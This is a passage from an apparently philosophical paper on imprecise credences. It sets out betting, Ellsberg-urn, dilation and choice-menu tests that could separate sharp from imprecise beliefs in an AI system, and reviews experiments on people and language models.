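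Carr's view differs slightly from the no-fact reading. She thinks it can be literally true that the delivery system has an imprecise credence relative to one system of measurement and a sharp credence relative to another, just as a bird can really be flying at 20 miles per hour even though a scientist could have measured its speed in kilometres per hour. Her view also differs from interpretationism. An interpretationist can believe in a uniquely correct set of contents, as Lewis's appeal to naturalness suggests, and someone can accept Carr's theory without thinking that ideal interpreters have anything to do with belief.

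If Carr is right, an interpreter can't use charity to decide whether the system's credence is sharp or imprecise. She argues that whether an agent is rational doesn't depend on how someone else describes it. Since sharp and imprecise descriptions can pick out the same state, she concludes that rationality can't require one and forbid the other, and that Elga and Joyce are both mistaken about what rationality requires. Refusing two bets that together guarantee a gain might still be irrational, but equally so under either description. Carr presents this conclusion as conditional and acknowledges that the measurement theory faces significant challenges.

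The answer depends largely on how freely an interpreter may change the decision rule. On the betting interpretation, a system with a gap between its buying and selling prices doesn't have a sharp credence, and Carr's alternative description is false. Someone who takes credence to be a more general measure of confidence has less reason to reject Carr's description. Even then, the gap is a fact about the system. A system with a credence of 0.55 that trades at 55 has different dispositions from one that waits for 40 or 70, and changing the scale doesn't remove that difference.

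The two descriptions also have to match for every other bet. In the carrier example, a system that uses ordinary maximisation and gives each carrier a probability of 0.5 of having the shipment would pay up to 50 for a contract that pays 100 if the less punctual one has it. A system with little evidence about the carriers and an imprecise credence about them might refuse to pay 50. To keep the descriptions equivalent, Carr would have to apply the unusual rule to this contract too, and say which further probabilities the sharp system is uncertain about. She allows that these could be subjective probabilities instead of facts about carriers or chances. Because no delivery record could settle a bet on a subjective probability, an interpreter who uses them can match almost any gap in prices, but cannot independently check that the system is uncertain about them.

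## Choices that would separate the readings

A purchase at 40 and a refusal at 70 can't show whether the delivery system's credence is sharp. The observer might find out by making offers to which a sharp system and an imprecise one would respond differently. In the examples below, utility is linear in money except where risk aversion comes up, and each offer goes to a separate copy of the same instance.

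### More prices, for buying and for selling

The obvious next offer is 55, the middle of the range. If the system has a sharp credence and maximises expected utility, it will buy only if its credence is at least 0.55 and decline only if it is at most 0.55, so either answer halves the range. Five offers, each at the middle of the remaining range, reduce the width from 0.3 to 0.3/2⁵, or about 0.009. For example, a system with a credence of 0.48 would decline at 55, buy at 47.5, and then decline at 51.25, 49.375 and 48.4375. The observer would conclude that its credence is between 0.475 and 0.485.

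But halving leads to a narrow range whatever the system is like, because the observer discards half of the remaining range after every answer. Suppose the system has a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 and buys only when no member of the set implies an expected loss. It declines all five offers, and the observer concludes that its credence is between 0.40 and 0.41. Further offers would seem to confirm this, because the system does have a single price above which it won't buy. If the observer asks the same system to *sell* the contract, so that it receives the price and pays out 100 if the shipment is late, it again declines all five offers. The observer now concludes that its credence is between 0.69 and 0.70.

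One switch point is therefore no proof of a sharp credence. The observer has to look for the buying price and the selling price and compare them:

| System | When it buys | When it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp credence of 0.55 | Below 55 | Above 55 |
| Set from 0.4 to 0.7, trades only if no member implies an expected loss | At 40 or less | At 70 or more |
| Set from 0.4 to 0.7, trades if some member implies an expected gain | Below 70 | Above 40 |
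| Set from 0.4 to 0.7, draws a new member for each offer | Always below 40, sometimes from 40 to 70 | Always above 70, sometimes from 40 to 70 |

The cautious system in the second row has a gap of 30 between its prices, and the bold one in the third row has an overlap of 30. The system in the last row has neither. At a price of 50, two thirds of its copies will buy and one third will sell, but a sharp system with noisy choices could produce the same proportions. So comparing the prices can reveal a credal set only if the system has a consistent policy, cautious or bold, for cases where the set's members disagree.

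Ordinary risk aversion also opens a gap between buying and selling prices. A system with a sharp credence of 0.55, funds of 100, and the square-root utility used earlier will pay at most 48.5 for the contract and won't sell it for less than 60.9. To distinguish risk aversion from imprecision, the observer needs a control in which the chances are known, such as the same contract on a draw from 100 tickets of which 55 win. A sharp system should have the same two prices for the shipment as for the draw, because it treats both as 55% chances. A system with the same utility function but a cautious policy and a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 would also have those prices for the draw, but its prices for the shipment would be 34.5 and 74.4.

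The observer doesn't know that 55 is the right number of winning tickets, so they may have to try several numbers. If some number reproduces both of the system's prices for the shipment, a sharp credence with risk aversion explains the gap between them. If no number does, something else must be widening the gap. The comparison is fair only if the lateness contract doesn't also insure the system against a late shipment. To address this, the observer could attach a matching penalty to the winning tickets or ask about shipments that belong to another company.

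### The Ellsberg urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices in 1961 for which risk aversion is no explanation at all. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball at random. The agent first chooses between bets I and II, and then between III and IV:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
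| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The chance of winning is known for I (1/3) and IV (2/3), but not for II or III. Many people choose I and IV, and this preference for bets with known chances is called ambiguity aversion.

No single probability function makes both choices strictly better than their alternatives. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, black and yellow, and let d be the difference in utility between winning 100 and winning nothing. Then

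EU(I) − EU(II) = (r − b) × d

EU(III) − EU(IV) = ((r + y) − (b + y)) × d = (r − b) × d

The two differences are equal, so an agent that strictly prefers I to II must also strictly prefer III to IV. This holds however risk-averse the agent is, because only two amounts of money are involved and d is positive for anyone who would rather have 100 than nothing.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, show that a similar pattern can arise when agents choose quantities. Suppose an agent has 11 to spend on three securities, one for each colour, that pay 1 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Black costs 1, red costs 2 and yellow costs 3, and the agent buys 2 of black, 3 of red and 1 of yellow. It could have swapped the amounts of black and red and saved 1, so it must think black less likely than red. Now exchange the prices of black and yellow. If the agent buys 1 of black, 3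 of red and 2 of yellow, it must think yellow less likely than red. But red has a probability of 1/3, so black and yellow can't both be less likely than red. This argument assumes only that the agent prefers better chances of more money, not that it maximises expected utility. Dembo and colleagues prove that an agent that uses several probability functions and maximises its lowest expected utility can make such choices.

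Levi takes the permissible probability functions to be those that give red 1/3 and divide the other 2/3 between black and yellow in any way. The expected payoff is 33 for bet I and between 0 and 67 for bet II, so each is best according to some function. The same is true of III, whose expected payoff ranges from 33 to 100, and IV, whose expected payoff is always 67. Each bet is therefore E-admissible in its own pair, and an agent may choose I and IV without breaking any rule. Levi adds that such an agent does not strictly prefer I to II, or IV to III, since expected utility does not determine the choice in either pair.

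The agent's ignorance of its own credence would not have this effect. Suppose it has a sharp credence in black but doesn't know its value. If the credence is 0.2, the agent should choose I and III. If it is 0.5, the agent should choose II and IV. If the agent has to guess, it should use the same guess for both choices, which again excludes the pattern. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, accordingly holds that sets of probabilities can make the Ellsberg choices permissible only if they represent belief that is really indeterminate. The urn therefore gives the most direct contrast between the black-box reading and the permissibility reading of any test in this section.

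An agent with a credence of exactly 1/3 in black could still choose I and IV, because it is indifferent in both cases and might break ties that way. Since the set-up treats black and yellow alike, 1/3 is the natural sharp credence. The observer can rule out this explanation by raising the prize for II and III from 100 to 101. An indifferent agent would then switch to II and III. An agent that still chooses I and IV is not maximising expected utility with any one probability function.

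E-admissibility permits the Ellsberg choices but doesn't predict them, because it also permits II and III. If the delivery system chose I and IV in nearly every copy, its credal set would be only part of the explanation. Steele makes this point about definite preferences in general. Levi adds a concern for security. His second test compares the lowest expected utilities of the E-admissible options, and it favours I (33 against 0) and IV (67 against 33). Steele finds a rule of this form very plausible, but argues that it departs further from expected utility theory than Levi allows.

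Ellsberg had a different rule, which Mahtani explains in a handbook chapter that is also called *Imprecise Probabilities*. The agent has a best estimate as well as a set, and scores each option by

x × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − x) × (lowest expected utility in the set)

where x is its confidence in the estimate. If the estimate gives each colour 1/3, bet I scores 33 and bet II scores 33x, while III scores 33 + 33x and IV scores 67. Any x below 1 leads to I and IV. But an agent that follows this rule has an exact estimate for every colour, and someone who shares Carr's flexible view of decision rules could call that estimate its credence and put the rest down to caution. The Ellsberg pattern thus excludes a sharp credence combined with ordinary maximisation. It leaves open a sharp credence combined with an unusual rule.

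The agent must also make the two choices separately. If one draw settles both bets, I and IV together pay 100 whatever colour is drawn, and so do II and III, so an agent that adds up its winnings has no reason to favour either pair. A person who answers both questions in one sitting may combine the bets this way. Giving the questions to two copies of a language model, each with only one question in its context, prevents this.

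### Suspicion as a rival explanation

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, explain Ellsberg's choices without a credal set. On their account, people use the rules of thumb mentioned earlier for dealing with sellers who can manipulate the odds, and they apply them even in a laboratory, where nobody can manipulate the odds. The choices would then be sensible when dealing with such a seller but a mistake in the laboratory.

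A suspicious agent can have a sharp credence each time it chooses. Offered bet II, it suspects that whoever filled the urn put in few black balls, and gives black a probability of 0.2, so it prefers bet I, which wins with a probability of 1/3. Offered bet III, it suspects that there are few yellow balls and gives yellow a probability of 0.2. Bet III then wins with a probability of 0.53 and bet IV with 0.67, so it prefers bet IV. The contradiction disappears because the agent's probabilities differ between the two choices.

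Suspicion about the other trader's motives can also explain a gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose the delivery system has a credence of 0.55 in lateness before anyone makes an offer. An offer to sell it the lateness contract suggests that the seller expects the shipment to be on time, which lowers the credence to 0.4. An offer to buy the contract suggests the opposite and raises it to 0.7. The system then buys at 40 or less and sells at 70 or more, like the cautious system with a credal set. The lottery control won't detect this, since nobody has inside knowledge of a fair draw. It would be better to have a random number generator choose both the price and the side of the trade, and to tell the system so.

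The observer can let the agent name black or yellow after the urn is sealed, so that whoever fills the urn doesn't know which colour to leave out. This also makes the test simpler, because black and yellow have a total probability of 2/3, so at least one of them must have a probability of 1/3 or more. If the prize is 101 for the named colour and 100 for red, an agent that maximises expected utility with any single probability function will never bet on red. A system that still bets on red is avoiding the unknown chance for some other reason. With a language model, however, an experimenter who has a copy of the system can find out in advance which colour it will probably name, and the system may take this into account.

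### Small improvements

An agent with no preference between two options may value them equally (indifference) or may not have ranked them (incomplete preference). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that small improvements distinguish the two cases. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it will prefer a slightly better version of A to B. If it has not ranked them, it may still have no preference between B and the improved A.

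A delivery system with a sharp credence of 0.55 is indifferent between buying at 55 and declining, so it should buy at 54. With a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected gain from buying runs from −15 to 15 at a price of 55 and from −14 to 16 at 54. At both prices, some credences in the set favor buying and others favor declining, so the discount does not settle the choice.

The observer cannot see indecision directly, however. A system that has to answer "buy" or "decline" will give one of those answers, and two refusals, at 55 and at 54, are exactly what a system with a sharp credence of 0.5 would produce. It helps to give the system something that it can keep. One copy starts with the lateness contract and another with its mirror image, which pays 100 if the shipment is on time. The observer then finds the smallest bonus for which each copy will swap its contract for the other:

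| System | Bonus needed to give up the lateness contract | Bonus needed to give up the mirror image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp credence of 0.55 | 10 | −10 (it would pay 10 to swap) | 0 |
| Set from 0.4 to 0.7, swaps only if no member implies an expected loss | 40 | 20 | 60 |

If swapping is free, the total is zero for any sharp credence. For the cautious system, the total is 200 times the width of its credal set, so the experiment shows both whether the credence is imprecise and how imprecise it is.

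A system that dislikes swapping could produce the same total. With a sharp credence of 0.5 and a reluctance worth 30, it would demand a bonus of 30 in each direction. The observer could test for this by offering to replace a contract with an identical one plus a bonus of 1. The cautious system accepts, because the swap gains 1 under every member of its set, while the reluctant system refuses anything below 30. This test would miss a reluctance that applies only to swaps between *different* contracts. To detect that, the observer could repeat the experiment with lottery tickets whose chances are known, where the total should be zero for the cautious system and 60 for the reluctant one.

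### Bets before and after news

News can also connect a bet whose chances the system knows to one whose chances it doesn't. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin where the system can't see it. A reliable dispatcher, who has seen the coin and knows whether the shipment will be late, has promised to say whether the two match. The dispatcher reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the shipment will be late.

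Let h be the system's credence in lateness before the news. The coin has no influence on the shipment, so the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Late | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | h/2 | (1 − h)/2 |
| Tails | h/2 | (1 − h)/2 |

The report leaves only heads with late and tails with on time, which had a total probability of 1/2. The new credence in heads is therefore

p(heads | report) = (h/2) / (1/2) = h

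Before the report, every function in the range from 0.4 to 0.7 gave heads a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, the probability of heads runs from 0.4 to 0.7. Statisticians call this widening dilation, and it happens on both readings. On the black-box reading, the system's new credence in heads is exact, but the observer no longer knows it because it equals a credence the observer never knew. On the permissibility reading, the system's belief about the coin has become imprecise.

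The philosopher Roger White uses a case like this to argue against imprecise credences. If you know nothing about the shipment, the report seems to tell you nothing about the coin. You could also have predicted the widening, since the opposite report would have widened your credence too, to a range from 0.3 to 0.6. Mahtani describes two replies. The first is that such a report is often relevant. If the proposition were that you had just won the lottery, learning that it matched heads would make you almost certain of tails. Someone with an imprecise credence is unsure whether the report favours heads or tails, and how strongly. The second reply is that your conditional credence in heads given the report was imprecise from the start.

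Whether or not dilation is reasonable, the observer can look for it. A sharp system should treat a bet on heads after the report exactly as it treated a bet on lateness before it. Suppose the observer offers one copy the lateness contract at 60 before the report, and another copy a contract at 60 that pays 100 for heads after the report. Spreading probability evenly from 0.4 to 0.7, as before, gives these predictions:

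| Lateness before the report | Heads after the report | If the credence is sharp | If the system draws a new member for each offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Buy | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Buy | Decline | 0 | 2/9 |
| Decline | Buy | 0 | 2/9 |
| Decline | Decline | 2/3 | 4/9 |

A cautious system's reaction is easier to recognise. Before the report, it will buy or sell the heads contract at 50. Afterwards, it will pay at most 40 and sell for at least 70. If the credence is sharp and utility is linear, the buying and selling prices stay equal as they move from 50 to 100h.

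The most likely rival explanation is that the system hasn't inferred what the report implies. A language model might keep pricing heads at 50 because the coin is fair. Its bets on heads then won't match its bets on lateness, even if its credence in lateness is exact. The observer can check this by replacing the shipment with a lottery draw that has a 70% chance of winning. The report that heads matches a win should raise the price of the heads contract to 70. If it doesn't, the system's response to the report about the shipment is weak evidence about its credence.

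News can also reverse an Ellsberg choice. In an example from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, with the colours changed to fit the urn above, the agent chooses bet IV over bet III and then learns that the ball is not yellow. Both bets would have paid 100 for yellow. Bet IV is now a bet on black, and bet III a bet on red. For an agent that maximises expected utility with a single probability function, a strict preference for IV means that b is greater than r, and the news does nothing to change that. But suppose the agent uses the whole set and maximises its lowest expected payoff. Given the news, the probability of red is

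(1/3) / (1/3 + b)

which runs from 1/3 to 1 as b falls from 2/3 to 0. The probability of black runs from 0 to 2/3. The agent now favours bet III, because its lowest expected payoff is 33 and that of bet IV is 0.

An agent that foresees this reversal may want to avoid the news. If it doesn't hear the news, it takes bet IV, which is worth 67. If it expects to hear whether the ball is yellow, it expects to take bet III, which is worth as little as 33 before the news. It would give up as much as 33 to stay uninformed. I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative expected value for an orthodox maximiser with a sharp credence.

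Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would find such behaviour absurd, and that a rational person who saw where Ellsberg's choices lead would abandon them. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent is paying for commitment rather than showing a dislike of information, because once the news arrives it will no longer want to carry out the plan it now thinks best. He adds that an agent can avoid the reversal and keep bet IV by letting its original plan govern its later choices. It must then give up what he calls consequentialism, the idea that only the remaining possibilities matter at each point. A reversal is therefore evidence against a sharp credence with ordinary maximisation, but the absence of a reversal may only mean that the system sticks to its plans.

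### Larger menus

An observer could in principle test whether each number from 0 to 1 belongs to the system's credal set. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, show how to build a menu for each probability function. A choice function picks out the acceptable options from any menu, and it is coherent if these are exactly the options that are best according to some member of a fixed set. With a single utility function, this amounts to E-admissibility without Levi's requirement that the set be convex.

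To find out whether a set contains a probability of 0.6 for lateness, the observer offers three ways to win the same prize:

| Option | Chance of the prize if the shipment is late | Chance if it is on time | Overall chance at 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ticket | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Lateness ticket | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% | 40% | 46.7% |
| On-time ticket | 0% | 100% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

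The plain ticket is one of the best options only at exactly 0.6. At any higher probability the lateness ticket is better, and at any lower one the on-time ticket is better. So if a system that follows E-admissibility will take the plain ticket, its set must contain 0.6. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that a menu of this kind exists for every probability function over finitely many states. Any two different credal sets therefore lead to different acceptable options on some menu, even if one of the sets is in separate pieces. Risk aversion makes no difference, because every option yields either the same prize or nothing.

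The menu for 0.5 has a plain ticket with a 50% chance of winning, a ticket that wins if the shipment is late, and a ticket that wins if it is on time. A system with a sharp credence can't be willing to take the plain ticket from both this menu and the menu for 0.6, because its credence would have to be 0.5 and 0.6 at once. A system whose credences form a set from 0.4 to 0.7 may take the plain ticket from both. If it maximises its lowest chance of winning, it will take the plain ticket from both, and from the menu for every other number strictly between 0.4 and 0.7.

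Menus can also show which rule a system follows. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare three rules on a menu much like the earlier one with the lateness contract at 45, its mirror image at 45, and no contract. With a set from 0.4 to 0.7, the results are:

- Maximising the lowest expected utility leads the system to buy nothing.
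- E-admissibility permits either contract but excludes buying nothing.
- Maximality permits all three options.

Instead of buying nothing, the system could toss a fair coin to decide which contract to buy, which would give it a higher expected gain, 5, under every member of the set. If the observer adds the coin toss to the menu, maximality no longer permits buying nothing, and a system that maximises its lowest expected utility switches to the toss. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* surveys further properties that distinguish such rules.

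Some of these distinctions are too fine for any experiment to detect. Schervish and colleagues describe two convex sets that differ in a single boundary point. E-admissibility treats them differently on one menu of three options, while rules that compare options in pairs never do. Nobody could detect that difference from a noisy system's choices. Their theorem also concerns all the options a system finds acceptable, and each choice reveals only one.

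### What copies add and random sampling takes away

An observer can partly recover the full list by giving the same menu to a thousand copies of the system and recording every option that any of them takes. Copying also lets the observer save the system's state before it receives a piece of news, and compare what it does with and without the news.

But this list is unreliable for a language model, because it also depends on how the software samples the model's answers. At a temperature of 1, the software draws answers at random, and every option has some chance of appearing, including options the system would consider clearly worse. With enough copies, at least one will choose the plain ticket from each menu, as though the credal set ran from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so copies with the same context should all give the same answer. The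 system then looks as though it accepts only one option, even if it would have found another equally acceptable.

Noise can also produce choices very similar to those produced by a credal set. Suppose one system draws a new credence from its credal set, which runs from 0.4 to 0.7, for each offer. Another has a sharp credence of 0.55 and follows the logit model with β at 7.5. When the price falls from 55 to 54, the share of copies that buy rises from 50% to 53.3% for both systems. At a price of 50, the share is 67% for the first system and 66% for the second.

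Raising the stakes might separate the readings. If the contract pays 1,000 and costs 500, the sharp system's expected advantage from buying is ten times as large, and under the logit model 99.9% of its copies will buy. In the other system the share stays at 67%, because multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which members of the set favour buying. The prediction for the sharp system assumes that the noise stays the same size in money as the stakes grow. The observer can check this assumption by raising the stakes on a lottery draw with a known 55% chance. If nearly all copies then buy the lottery contract at 500 but only two thirds buy the lateness contract, noise of this kind doesn't explain the two-thirds share.

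If each copy reasons before it answers, one may arrive at a credence of 0.48 and another at 0.63, and each may then act on its own figure. To test this, the observer can save a copy at the end of its reasoning, duplicate it, and offer the contract at 50 to one duplicate and at 55 to the other. If the reasoning has produced an exact credence, then, apart from noise, the first duplicate will never decline at 50 while the second buys at 55. Pairs taken from different stretches of reasoning will do this about one time in six, if their credences are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.7. This result would show that the system has a sharp credence once it has finished reasoning. It would leave open whether the system had an imprecise credence about the shipment before it started, or none.

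## Experiments on incomplete preference and ambiguity

Experimenters have run several of these tests on people, and cruder versions on language models. The results need careful interpretation because an agent with an exact credence may still fail to rank two options, for example if it has no settled attitude to risk.

### Imprecise beliefs and imprecise tastes

Economists distinguish imprecise beliefs from imprecise tastes. In Truman Bewley's theory of imprecise beliefs, an agent has one utility function and a set of probability functions. It prefers one option to another only if every probability function in the set gives that option the higher expected utility. In Robert Aumann's theory of imprecise tastes, the agent has one probability function and a set of utility functions, and every utility function must give the preferred option the higher expected utility. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*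 (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) gives the example of someone who can't decide between two insurance policies. The person may be unsure how likely they are to fall ill, or how much risk they can tolerate.

Imprecise tastes can look much like an imprecise credence. Suppose the delivery system can buy a contract that pays 100 if a ticket drawn at random from 100 is one of the 55 winners, so it knows the chance exactly. With linear utility, it should buy at any price below 55. With the square-root utility used earlier and funds of 100, it should buy only below about 48.5. If its attitude to risk is unsettled between these two, it has no preference about buying at 53, and cutting the price to 52 doesn't create one. An observer who tests it with small improvements would correctly conclude that its preferences are incomplete, but its credence is exactly 0.55.

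Nielsen and Rigotti tried to separate the two sources in an online experiment with more than 1,300 people. The subjects compared gambles on the Merriam-Webster Dictionary's word of the day. One gamble paid $2 if the word three days later was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Subjects could rank two gambles, say that they were indifferent, or say that they didn't know. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the rankings, and paid them according to what those preferences implied in a question the person never faced. Subjects who didn't know therefore had a reason to say so instead of guessing.

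In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but they said so in only about 3% of all comparisons. The researchers also asked people for the probability that the word would be a verb, and whether they were certain of that figure. Of the 47% who were uncertain, 43% had left at least one pair of gambles unranked, compared with 36% of those who were certain. People who gave wider ranges of probabilities were no more likely to leave gambles unranked.

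If imprecise beliefs were the main cause, people who were certain of their probabilities should rarely have had trouble ranking gambles. But nobody paid the subjects to report their certainty accurately, and someone with a sharp credence may give a range for other reasons, such as knowing little about the dictionary's conventions. Better evidence comes from a version in which Nielsen and Rigotti told subjects that the chance was exactly one third or one half. The same percentage of subjects left gambles unranked, and the share of comparisons they left unranked fell only slightly. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness came from tastes.

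So an incomplete preference is not by itself evidence of an imprecise credence. If the delivery system declines to rank the lateness contract against an alternative, the observer again needs a control case with known chances.

Nielsen and Rigotti also made the same people choose in every comparison. About 95% reversed at least one strict preference they had stated when they could say they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti treat such reversals as indirect signs of incompleteness, partly because they were most common in the comparisons that other subjects had left unranked. But people also make more mistakes when a comparison is hard, and someone with complete preferences who sometimes errs would reverse some choices too. Reversals by a language model are even weaker evidence, because random sampling alone may change its answers.

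### Bets with a single prize

An experimenter can keep an agent's tastes from affecting its choice by offering a bet on an event and a lottery with the same two payoffs. As with Ellsberg's bets, the agent's attitude to risk then makes no difference. If the agent has a sharp credence, it prefers the bet exactly when its credence in the event is higher than the lottery's chance of winning.

Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, use this comparison to measure the incompleteness of beliefs. They measure the range of winning chances over which the agent prefers neither the bet nor the lottery. They prove that, for an agent with a set of probability functions and a set of utility functions, the width of this range equals the event's upper probability minus its lower probability. To measure the incompleteness of tastes, they compare a lottery with certain sums of money. Comparing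 the bet with certain sums would mix the incompleteness of beliefs with that of tastes.

For example, a delivery system might have funds of 100, a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7, and a utility function unsettled between linear and square-root. It would receive the bets for free.

| Comparison | Range in which the system has no preference | What the width measures |
|---|---|---|
| A prize of 100 if the shipment is late, or a lottery for the same prize | Lottery chances from 40% to 70% | Belief |
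| A 55% chance of 100, or a certain sum | Sums from 50.8 to 55 | Taste |
| A prize of 100 if the shipment is late, or a certain sum | Sums from 35.9 to 70 | Both together |

Karni and Vierø also design payment schemes that give people an incentive to report these ranges truthfully. Their proof assumes that any probability function in one set can be paired with any utility function in the other, the cross product rule that Levi defended. The measure of belief does not need this assumption, because the comparison has the same result for every utility function.

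Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran an experiment of a similar kind. Their subjects compared a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn of unknown composition with lotteries whose chances they knew, and could let a random draw decide between the two. About half the subjects behaved as a flexible version of Bewley's theory predicts. Ordinary indifference can't explain why someone leaves the decision to a random draw at a whole range of chances, because a person who is indifferent between the bet and a 45% lottery should prefer a 46% lottery to the bet. (Experimenters do have to allow for indifference. When Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people select more than one item from a menu of gift cards, they selected both items on 16% of the two-item menus.)

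A preference for randomness is harder to rule out. Someone who dislikes unknown chances may prefer a mixture of the bet and the lottery because the result then depends less on the unknown urn. Such a person's preferences are still complete. Cettolin and Riedl therefore asked subjects how much they would pay to be able to mix, and interpreted an unwillingness to pay anything as a sign of incompleteness.

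Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, took a different approach, with bets on which of two shapes was larger. There was only one prize, and anyone who wants the prize prefers to bet on the larger shape, so any difficulty in choosing comes from belief. The researchers could make the comparison harder by giving the shapes more sides of different lengths. Each subject answered three questions:

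- Which shape do you want to bet on, or with what probability should we choose one for you?
- At what winning chance would you switch from a bet on the left shape to a lottery for the same prize?
- At what winning chance would you switch from a bet on the right shape?

For the last two questions, a subject could give a range instead of a single number. If the researchers then randomly drew a lottery within that range, the subject received either the bet or the lottery, with equal chances. A person with a sharp credence who maximises expected utility gives single numbers that add up to 100%. A person with a credal set who maximises their lowest chance of winning also gives single numbers, but these may add up to less. With a set from 45% to 55%, for example, they would give 45% for each shape.

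Halevy and colleagues discuss a subject who gives the range from 45% to 55% for both shapes. When the lottery's chance of winning is 54%, this person has in effect chosen an even mixture of bet and lottery over the lottery itself. The mixture with the left-hand bet wins with probability 0.77 if the left shape is larger and 0.27 if it isn't, and the mixture with the right-hand bet has these probabilities reversed. Anyone who finds both mixtures at least as good as the lottery, and doesn't mind hedging, should find an even combination of the two at least as good too. But that combination wins with probability 0.52 whichever shape is larger, which is worse than 0.54. So complete preferences don't explain the answers, even if they include a liking for hedging. Bewley's theory can explain them, because some members of the credal set favour the bet over the 54% lottery and others favour the lottery,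 so the person has no preference and lets chance decide.

Many choices in the experiment fitted a single probability function. The rest were almost always inconsistent with the common theories in which an agent has several probability functions but complete preferences, and often with much more general theories of complete preference. Many subjects made choices that were inconsistent with the general theories in some rounds but not others. Of the experiments on people described here, this one gives the most direct evidence of imprecise credence, because its design rules out tastes as an explanation and arithmetic rules out most kinds of hedging.

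It isn't conclusive, because giving a range barely reduces a subject's chance of winning. Suppose someone with a sharp credence of 0.5 lazily answers "45% to 55%", and the experimenter draws the lottery's chance uniformly from 0 to 1. The range matters in only a tenth of draws, and even then the bet and the lottery are nearly equally good. On average, the person's chance of winning falls by about an eighth of a percentage point. However, Halevy and colleagues found that subjects tended to spend more time on rounds in which they gave ranges, which suggests that they weren't answering lazily.

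In a recent experiment by Dembo and colleagues, people chose quantities of securities, and their choices were as consistent with expected utility when the chances were unknown as when they were known. Theories other than expected utility had more to explain when the chances were unknown, and individuals differed a great deal. But the subjects had to choose some combination of securities, so they couldn't show directly that they had no preference.

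### Urns offered to language models

In the two-urn version of Ellsberg's problem, one urn contains 50 black balls and 50 white balls, and the other contains 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. According to *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017), about 60% of people choose the known urn both when black wins and when white wins. As in the three-colour version, no sharp credence makes both choices strictly better.

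Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave language models a choice of this kind. In their example prompt, the known urn contains 25 red balls and 25 black ones, and the other contains 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. The researchers varied the prize and the order of the options. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger tendency than people usually show. Olmo3-7B Instruct appeared neutral, but its choices largely followed the order of the options.

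In that prompt, however, both urns pay only if the ball is red. A model that gives red a probability of 0.45 in the unknown urn should choose the known urn every time, whatever its attitude to risk. It might reach that credence through the kind of suspicion that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe. The result is therefore compatible with a sharp credence below one half. To rule this out, the experimenters would have to give other copies of the model the same urns with black as the winning colour.

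Tak and colleagues also weakened the tendency in Qwen3-4B by adding a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activations. This might have raised the model's credence in red or made it less cautious about unknown chances, and bets on one colour can't show which.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, did offer bets on both colours, using two questions from Ellsberg's original paper. They put the questions 100 times each to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2023 or 2024. All four models chose the known urn for both colours in every run. Suspicion is a less likely explanation here, because both questions were in the same prompt and nobody can fill an urn with too few red balls *and* too few black ones. (It remains possible, since the prompt also told the models to treat the scenarios as completely separate.)

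Choosing the known urn in all 400 runs doesn't exclude a sharp credence of 0.5 in each colour, because a model with that credence is indifferent between the urns and may always break the tie in favour of the known one. Giving the known urn only 45 winning balls out of 100 would remove the tie, just as a slightly larger prize for the unknown bets did in the three-colour version.

### Patterns learned from published experiments

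A language model may also have been trained on descriptions of the experiment. Textbooks, articles and lecture notes have described the urns and the usual answers since Ellsberg's paper appeared in 1961. A model that has learned to continue such texts could choose the urn whose contents are known because people in those texts do, without relying on any belief about the balls.

The uniformity of the answers fits this suspicion. If about 60% of people choose the known urn twice, a model that reproduced the full variety of human behaviour would choose it twice in about 60% of runs, while a model that had learned the standard answer might do so in every run. But a model with a firm policy of avoiding unknown chances would be just as uniform, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

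Both explanations also fit the other results of Bini and colleagues. Larger and more advanced models gave answers closer to the typical human ones on questions about preference, and more correct answers on questions about belief, such as whether a small sample is as reliable as a large one. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback is partly responsible for the human-like preferences, and larger training sets and greater computing power for the correct beliefs. But the belief questions also come from famous experiments, and texts that discuss them usually explain the right answer. The Ellsberg choices have no agreed right answer, and many authors defend the common pattern as reasonable. A model that had learned what has been written about each question might produce much the same results.

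For an interpretationist, a disposition counts even if a model learned it from a textbook. People also learn from others to distrust unknown odds. The important question is how far the disposition extends. If a model avoids the unknown urn but buys and sells the lateness contract at one price, the best interpretation is probably that it has learned something about urns, and its credence about the shipment may still be sharp.

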